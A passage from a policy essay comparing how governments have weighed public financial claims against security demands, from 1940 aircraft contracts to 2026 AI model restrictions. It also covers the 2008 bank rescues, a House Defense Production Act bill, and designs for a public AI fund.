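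Redistribution was only one purpose of the campaign. Officials also worried about risky lending at Ant and about who controlled the companies' data. Days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in 2021, regulators opened a data-security investigation and ordered app stores to remove its app. State investors took a 1 percent stake in an important subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. A stake that small brings in almost no income, so its main purpose was presumably control.

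### Rivalry or slow growth?

Official support returned in stages. In March 2022, Vice Premier Liu He promised to finish the regulatory campaign soon, and a month later the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, promised to support platform companies. In July 2023, the state planning agency praised Tencent, Alibaba and the delivery company Meituan for their investments in advanced technology. Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Jack Ma, in February 2025, a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a cheap and capable AI model. A week after the meeting, Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years.

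The timing suggests that the government eased pressure on the companies more because of slow growth than because of rivalry with the United States. When Liu spoke, Chinese technology shares were collapsing and the property market was in crisis. By the time of the Politburo's promise, Shanghai was locked down against Covid-19. The economy grew by only 3 percent in 2022, against a target of about 5.5 percent, and urban youth unemployment was almost 20 percent that summer. The first broad American controls on AI chips came later, in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November.

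Technological rivalry was also intense during the campaign, as the United States had been restricting sales to Huawei since 2019, but this did not protect Alibaba. Rivalry may even have hurt the platform companies at first, because some officials thought that shopping and gaming apps drew engineers and money away from chips.

Rivalry explains the later support much better, especially its concentration on AI. Once AI models became important, the state needed the data centers, engineers and cash that Alibaba and Tencent had. But growth was still weak in 2025, and officials wanted private companies to invest and hire, so the effects of rivalry and weak growth are hard to separate after 2022.

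The companies were also not free to buy the chips they wanted. Chinese demand for AI computing power was growing quickly in 2026, but Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports of H200 chips. AsiaOne reports that several of the biggest internet companies obtained only about 10,000 each, although Washington had been willing to let them buy many more.

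## What decides which goal prevails, and whether institutions can protect the public's share

The two goals conflicted in ten decisions since 1940. The table leaves out the 1954 Atomic Energy Act, the 1962 satellite law, the Intel and US Steel deals, and China's campaign against its technology companies, because in those cases nobody had to choose between the goals or other motives explain the choice better.

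| Case | Distributive demand | Strategic demand | Decision | What the public kept | What the security side kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 1940 | A cap on arms profits | Planes quickly | Congress suspended the cap | A new excess profits tax | Willing suppliers |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Civilian power and open research | Bombs and secrecy | Congress put defense first | Civilian management, medical isotopes | Secrecy and first use of uranium |
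| Iranian oil, 1951–54 | Income and control for Iran | Western control of supply | Britain and the US helped overthrow Mosaddeq | Half the profits | Control of production |
| AT&T, 1956 | A breakup | An intact defense contractor | Settlement without a breakup | Free use of existing patents | The whole Bell System |
| Alaskan oil, 1973 | Higher royalties from exports | Oil for American buyers | Export ban for 22 years | Reduced royalties | Nearly all the oil |
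| AT&T, 1982 | Competition | One manager for the network | Breakup | Competition in long distance | An emergency contact office |
| Norwegian gas, 2022 | Full income from high prices | Cheaper gas for allies | Norway opposed a price cap | The income | More gas, at market prices |
| Nvidia chips, 2025 | Revenue from China | Fewer chips for China | Washington allowed sales for a fee | 15 to 25 percent of revenue | A ban on the newest chips |
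| Anthropic, June 2026 | Public access | No foreign access | The Commerce Department restricted two models | Access again from July 1 | Extra safeguards |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Public access | A limited first release | OpenAI held the models back | Broad release after 12 days | A short delay |

Security came first in seven of the ten. The exceptions are AT&T in 1982, Norway and Nvidia.

But "came first" can mean three things: controlling the technology, getting it sooner, or getting the money. The security side mostly wanted control or speed, while the public's supporters often wanted money, which could come later, so both could get much of what they wanted. The Army got its planes, and the Treasury taxed the companies that built them. Western companies controlled Iran's oil production, and Iran received half the profits. Such a split was impossible in Alaska because the rule about where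 the oil could go itself lowered the oil's price. It also failed for atomic power because secrecy excluded many of the engineers who might have built civilian plants.

Officials sometimes have a good reason to put security first, because they can end a delay but usually can't undo a sale or a leak. But this only justifies a short delay, and some delays were very long. Iran, for example, did not get operating control of its oil fields until 1973.

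### Five explanations

Urgency, the most obvious explanation, seems to affect how quickly officials act more than which goal they choose. It fits the summer of 1940, when France had just fallen, and the order to Anthropic, but not the AT&T case. In 1952, with American soldiers fighting in Korea, the attorney general refused to suspend the antitrust case, and the government settled it more than two years after the armistice. Urgency also doesn't explain why Norway kept its gas income during the largest European war since 1945, or why Washington allowed chip sales to China during an AI race between the two countries.

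It may matter more whether the public has its own means of collecting money, such as a tax. The excess profits tax brought in about $40 billion after Congress gave up the profit cap, and Norway's oil tax collected most of the windfall in 2022. Atomic energy had no similar tax or royalty, and citizens received no dividend from it. AT&T again doesn't fit the pattern well, since the Justice Department used an antitrust suit both times but got much less in 1956 than in 1982. A fee on foreign sales, like Nvidia's, can also give officials a reason to relax security controls.

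Writing the public's claim into law before a crisis did little to protect it. Congress suspended the 1934 profit cap when suppliers refused orders. The main antitrust law, which dated from 1890, was already in force for both AT&T settlements. Iran's parliament had nationalized the oil industry before the coup. The profit cap did help the public in 1940, though, because Congress could trade it for the new tax. Customers who lose access to a model because of a private letter from an official have no similar chance to bargain.

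The two AT&T cases come closest to an experiment on whether it matters who decides. The company, the law and the Defense Department's objection were much the same, but the officials were different. Before the Pentagon's letter arrived, Attorney General Brownell had already said he wanted to end the first case, while William Baxter had promised to fight the second. Officials' views explain other cases less well. The same Congress that tightened the profit cap in June 1940 suspended it in October. The Commerce Department, under the same secretary, approved chips for China in 2025 and cut off foreign users of Claude in 2026. The explanation can also become circular, because one can always say afterward that officials got what they wanted. It is useful only where there is evidence of their views beforehand, as there is for AT&T.

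The theory that mass conscription leads people to demand heavy taxes on wealth fits only the 1940 case, where it may help explain why wartime tax rates rose so high. About 16 million Americans had served in the armed forces by the end of World War II, yet the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave citizens no direct claim on income from atomic energy. Norwegians in 2022 and American telephone customers in 1982 did well without mass sacrifice.

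The views of the people in charge are therefore the best guide to which goal came first, and a separate tax or royalty is the best guide to how much money the public kept. Compromise was also easier when the losing side could accept a lesser substitute. The military got an emergency contact office instead of a single telephone company, and Anthropic's customers got a model with stricter safeguards rather than no model.

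### A small and lopsided sample

Ten cases are too few to establish that security usually prevails. If each outcome were a coin toss, security would win at least seven of ten about 17 percent of the time. The cases are also not independent, since two involve AT&T and two date from June 2026, under the same administration. If the June 2026 cases are counted as one, and Iran is excluded because Iranians had no vote in London or Washington, security prevails in five of eight cases.

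Eight of the ten decisions were American. They are also well known because they involved a war, a coup or a famous company. When an agency quietly decides against a restriction, the decision is rarely written about, so the sample may exaggerate how often security prevails. The sample also misses public schemes that officials never dared to propose, which biases it the other way.

A better test would start with a complete list of decisions, such as the secrecy orders that the US government places on patent applications. Several thousand of these orders are in force at any time. Researchers could check how long each order lasted, what the inventor lost, and whether the government paid for the loss. This would cover only one kind of restriction in one country, but it would include routine cases.

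### Do crisis powers outlast the crisis?

Even if governments put security first in only some disputes, the effects could accumulate if they keep the powers they acquire. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs found that the US government took on new powers during wars and depressions, gave up only some of them afterward, and never returned to its earlier path. He compared this to a ratchet, which turns in only one direction. New agencies and the businesses that benefit from them resist cuts, and courts treat earlier emergency measures as precedents. Higgs particularly emphasized beliefs, because people who have lived with a power for several years stop seeing it as exceptional.

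Congress has, for example, reauthorized provisions of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It has also expanded the act's definition of national defense to include disaster preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Grabow argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that the law has become a general-purpose tool that presidents of both parties use to subsidize favored industries.

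The act's history also includes evidence that Higgs's ratchet is not very reliable. Congress let four of the act's original seven parts lapse in 1953, including the powers to control wages and prices and to requisition property. The rest were not in force from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included all the fighting in the Gulf War.

Critics also doubt that crises explain the growth of government in general. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet its government spends a larger share of the economy than the US government does. Congress created Medicare, one of the largest federal programs, in 1965 without a war or depression to prompt it. In 1993 the economist Randall Holcombe tested the theory on federal spending and found that ratchets did not explain its long-term growth well. Higgs can reply that he was writing mainly about the government's powers, which spending figures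 do not measure. But powers are hard to count, so it is hard to say what evidence would prove him wrong.

Some distributive measures also outlasted their crises. Congress revived the renegotiation of military contracts during the Korean War and kept it until 1976. The excess profits tax on companies ended in 1945, returned during the Korean War, and ended again in 1953. Withholding income tax from wages, which began as a wartime practice in 1943, never ended, so the lasting taxes fell on ordinary workers.

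The AI controls of 2026 have so far followed the pattern Higgs described. The Commerce Department withdrew its order to Anthropic after 18 days, but the government kept its new system for reviewing models before release. Six months is too short to tell whether that system will become permanent.

### What the 2008 rescues showed

During the 2008 financial crisis, the US and British governments became large shareholders in companies they regulated. They tried several ways of separating their roles as shareholder and regulator.

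| Holding | Main terms | Amount committed | Amount recovered | Last shares sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | Mostly non-voting preferred shares | $245 billion | $275 billion | Most large banks repaid by 2010 |
| AIG, an insurer | Almost 80 percent, first held by a trust | $182 billion | $205 billion | 2012 |
| General Motors | 61 percent, with votes on major matters only | $50 billion | $39 billion | 2013 |
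| Lloyds | 43 percent, managed at arm's length | £20 billion | £21 billion | 2017 |
| Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) | Up to 84 percent, managed at arm's length | £46 billion | £35 billion | 2025 |

The figures leave out inflation and the cost of government borrowing. Both matter most for RBS, because Britain took more than 16 years to sell its stake.

The Treasury's preferred shares in American banks paid a dividend of 5 percent a year for five years and 9 percent after that, which encouraged the banks to buy them back. The shares carried almost no votes, but a bank that missed six quarterly dividends had to let the Treasury choose two directors. Congress still intervened in the banks' affairs. In February 2009, it restricted executive pay at companies that had not yet repaid their rescue money, and several banks hurried to repay it.

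At General Motors the government had enough votes to control the company, so the Obama administration promised to use them only on major questions such as the choice of directors. Members of Congress made no such promise, and Representative Barney Frank persuaded the company to delay closing a parts warehouse in his Massachusetts district. Congress also passed a law giving a right to arbitration to dealers that General Motors and Chrysler had dropped.

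Governments have imposed stricter rules on companies they partly owned. Congress tightened American banking rules in 2010, while the government still owned most of AIG. In 2013 Britain required large banks to separate household banking from investment banking, although this was costly for RBS and Lloyds, which it partly owned. Washington also set tougher fuel standards while it owned most of General Motors. scenarica, the newsletter that warned about public stakes in AI, argues that earlier stakes caused little trouble because regulators and shareholders both wanted healthy companies, whereas an AI safety agency may have to reduce a company's value on purpose. But bank regulators also do this whenever they make banks hold more capital or give up a profitable business.

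The evidence of favoritism is better in taxation. A company that changes owners can normally use only a small part of its past losses to reduce later taxes, but the Treasury exempted the companies it had rescued. The legal scholar Mark Ramseyer and the economist Eric Rasmusen calculated that General Motors kept about $45 billion in past losses, which could save it up to $15.8 billion at the 35 percent tax rate of the time. The government owned 61 percent of the company, so its share of that benefit would have been about $9.6 billion, and the other shareholders could gain more than $6 billion at taxpayers' expense. The Treasury argued that Congress had written the rule to stop companies from trading in tax losses, not to hinder rescues.

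Britain separated ownership from regulation more formally. In November 2008 it created UK Financial Investments (UKFI), a Treasury-owned company, to manage the government's bank shares. UKFI was supposed to protect the taxpayers' investment and leave daily business to the banks' managers. A different agency supervised the banks, but the Treasury both owned UKFI and prepared the banking laws.

UKFI could not protect RBS from politics. In January 2012 the bank's chief executive, Stephen Hester, gave up a bonus worth almost £1 million after politicians objected. In 2013 a parliamentary commission recommended abolishing UKFI because it thought the arm's-length arrangement disguised government control. RBS paid ordinary shareholders no dividend for about ten years, so a public fund that depended on those dividends would have had no income.

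These rescues are an imperfect guide to AI because the governments wanted to sell their shares as soon as they could, while a public AI fund would keep its shares indefinitely. CFR's hosts stressed that Washington had sold its stakes in AIG and General Motors in about five years. RBS is the closest match in how long the government kept its shares, and the arm's-length arrangement worked worst there.

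### The House bill on federal stakes

The legal basis for the government's current stakes is disputed. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes*, argues that the Pentagon has never stated what law allows its purchases and that the likely justifications fail. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the mining company MP Materials told the securities regulator that the Pentagon had used section 303 of the Defense Production Act, which allows financial incentives to companies but does not mention shares.

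A government can keep a stake in a company even when its legal authority to take it is in doubt. In 2015 a federal court ruled that the Federal Reserve had no legal right to demand almost 80 percent of AIG in return for a loan. But the court awarded the shareholders nothing, because the company would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court threw out the ruling in 2017, holding that the shareholder who sued had no right to bring those claims.

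H.R. 7688, the House bill to renew the Defense Production Act, would allow share purchases under section 303 within limits. The text published by the U.S. Congress sets these conditions:

- The purchase must leave the government with less than 15 percent of the company's shares.
- The manager of the act's fund must first report to Congress that the company cannot raise equity from private investors on commercially reasonable terms.
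- Congress must receive the investment documents within ten days, including any terms that give the government a say in running the company.
- Officials must try to sell the shares as soon as commercially feasible, while considering national security.
- An annual report must explain the reason for each holding and estimate its gain or loss.

The bill would transfer management of the fund from the defense secretary to the Treasury secretary. An official who wanted to buy shares in a weapons supplier would then need a finding from a different department. The bill would also bar these incentives for any company in which the president, the vice president, a member of the committee that oversees the act, or one of their close relatives holds 20 percent or more of any class of shares. The equity clauses do not limit the government's votes as a shareholder.

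The bill's equity clauses cover only shares acquired under the Defense Production Act, so they would not settle the lawsuit over Intel, whose shares the government bought mostly with CHIPS Act money. One of CFR's hosts, however, expected the bill to give the government's existing portfolio a legal basis.

The bill would not suit a public AI fund either. OpenAI announced a $122 billion funding round in 2026. Even if it raised only a third of that, as CFR's other host believes, it could hardly claim that private investors were unwilling to buy its shares. The bill's requirement to sell shares also conflicts with a fund that pays citizens for decades. OpenAI's offer to donate shares would probably need a separate law.

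The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April. The Congressional Research Service had found no matching Senate bill by mid-August. The old act was due to expire on September 30, so the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) put an extension into a stopgap funding bill. The president signed the stopgap, which funds the government through December 11, on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The extension kept the act in force but did not adopt the House bill's limits on shareholdings.

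Congress is also considering other approaches. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a $250 million account for Pentagon investments. The account could pay only for critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Panel Seeks to Limit Pentagon Equity Stakes in Firms* (2026), so AI developers would not qualify. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have banned using the act's investment money to buy any shares.

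In November a coalition that included conservative and progressive groups asked Congress to drop the share-buying provisions from the annual defense bill. Their letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Warns Against Plan to Codify Government Ownership of Equity Stakes* (2026), argues that such stakes would distort later defense budgets. If the Pentagon owned part of a supplier and then asked for money to buy its products, legislators could not easily tell whether the armed forces needed the products or the Pentagon was protecting its investment. This is a strong objection to letting the Pentagon hold the shares, but a weaker one to a separate fund with no role in buying weapons.

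### Four designs and a blocked release

In the earlier example, blocking an OpenAI model lowers the company's value by 10 percent and costs a 5 percent public stake about $4.3 billion. The four main designs for protecting the public's share would each handle this case differently.

Ordinary non-voting shares would lose just as much, although officials could not use them to get the board to hold back a model. Preferred shares like the ones the Treasury bought in 2008 would offer more protection. A $42.6 billion holding with a 5 percent dividend would pay $2.1 billion a year, or about $6 per American, whether or not the government blocked the model. But OpenAI would have to pay the dividend while it was still losing money. The public would also miss most of the gain if AI took over much of the economy. In 2008 the Treasury dealt with this problem by also taking warrants, which let it profit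 if bank shares rose.

An independent manager could control the shares instead of the officials who review models. The law would have to bar the manager from taking part in those reviews and from learning about them before the public does. Otherwise the fund could sell its shares before other investors learned that a model had been blocked. Norway's fund avoids much of this conflict by investing only abroad, which a U.S. fund that holds shares in American AI companies could not do.

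The payment rule matters as much as the choice of manager. The Sanders bill limits what Congress may spend based on the fund's average value over one year, while Alaska uses a five-year average. If a strict industry-wide rule cut the value of a $7 trillion fund by 10 percent for six months, the maximum payment would fall by $17.5 billion, or $51 per American, under the one-year average. Under a five-year average, it would fall by $3.5 billion in the first year, or $10 per American. The fund would lose the same amount either way, but voters would have less reason to press for an early release under the five-year average. UKFI's experience suggests that a longer averaging period would work better than telling politicians not to interfere.

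Taxation without ownership appeals to scenarica because a government that only taxes a company "can still afford to say no." In this example, however, the Treasury could lose up to $22.6 billion in corporate tax, although voters would notice that less than a fall in the shares. Congress could instead tax something that a blocked release would not affect. In 2011 Britain began to tax large banks on their debts and other liabilities as well as their profits. A similar charge on AI developers' computing capacity would bring in the same revenue during a block. But the developer would have to pay it while the block stopped it from earning money, which could ruin a small company.

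Compensation is the most direct remedy, but American courts rarely order it for this kind of loss. In 1942 the government closed most gold mines to free miners and equipment for war work. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had not taken over the mines or used them. A developer whose model the government blocked but did not use would probably face the same objection.

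Congress can still promise compensation by law, as it has before. Since 1951, inventors have been able to claim compensation for losses caused by a secrecy order on a patent application. In 1980, when President Carter stopped the sale of about 17 million tons of grain to the Soviet Union, the government took over exporters' contracts and bought grain to support prices. Farmers still complained of losses, but the government accepted that they should not bear the whole cost of its foreign policy.

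If the government blocked the release of an AI model, compensating every shareholder would cost $85.2 billion, 95 percent of which would go to private investors. Doing so would also reward a company for building something too dangerous to sell. Compensating only the public fund would cost $4.3 billion. Citizens as a group would be no richer, because the money would come from their own taxes, but their dividend would not depend on whether the model came out. Taking the money from the budget of the agency that ordered the block would give the agency a reason to end the block promptly, but also a reason not to issue a justified order, so a general emergency fund would be safer.

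None of these payments would restore a customer's access to a model, which is what the public lost in June 2026. An expiry date on blocks would help more. For example, a block could end after 30 days unless officials renewed it and published their reasons. An expiry date forces a new decision, but the long history of the Defense Production Act shows that it can't prevent repeated renewals.
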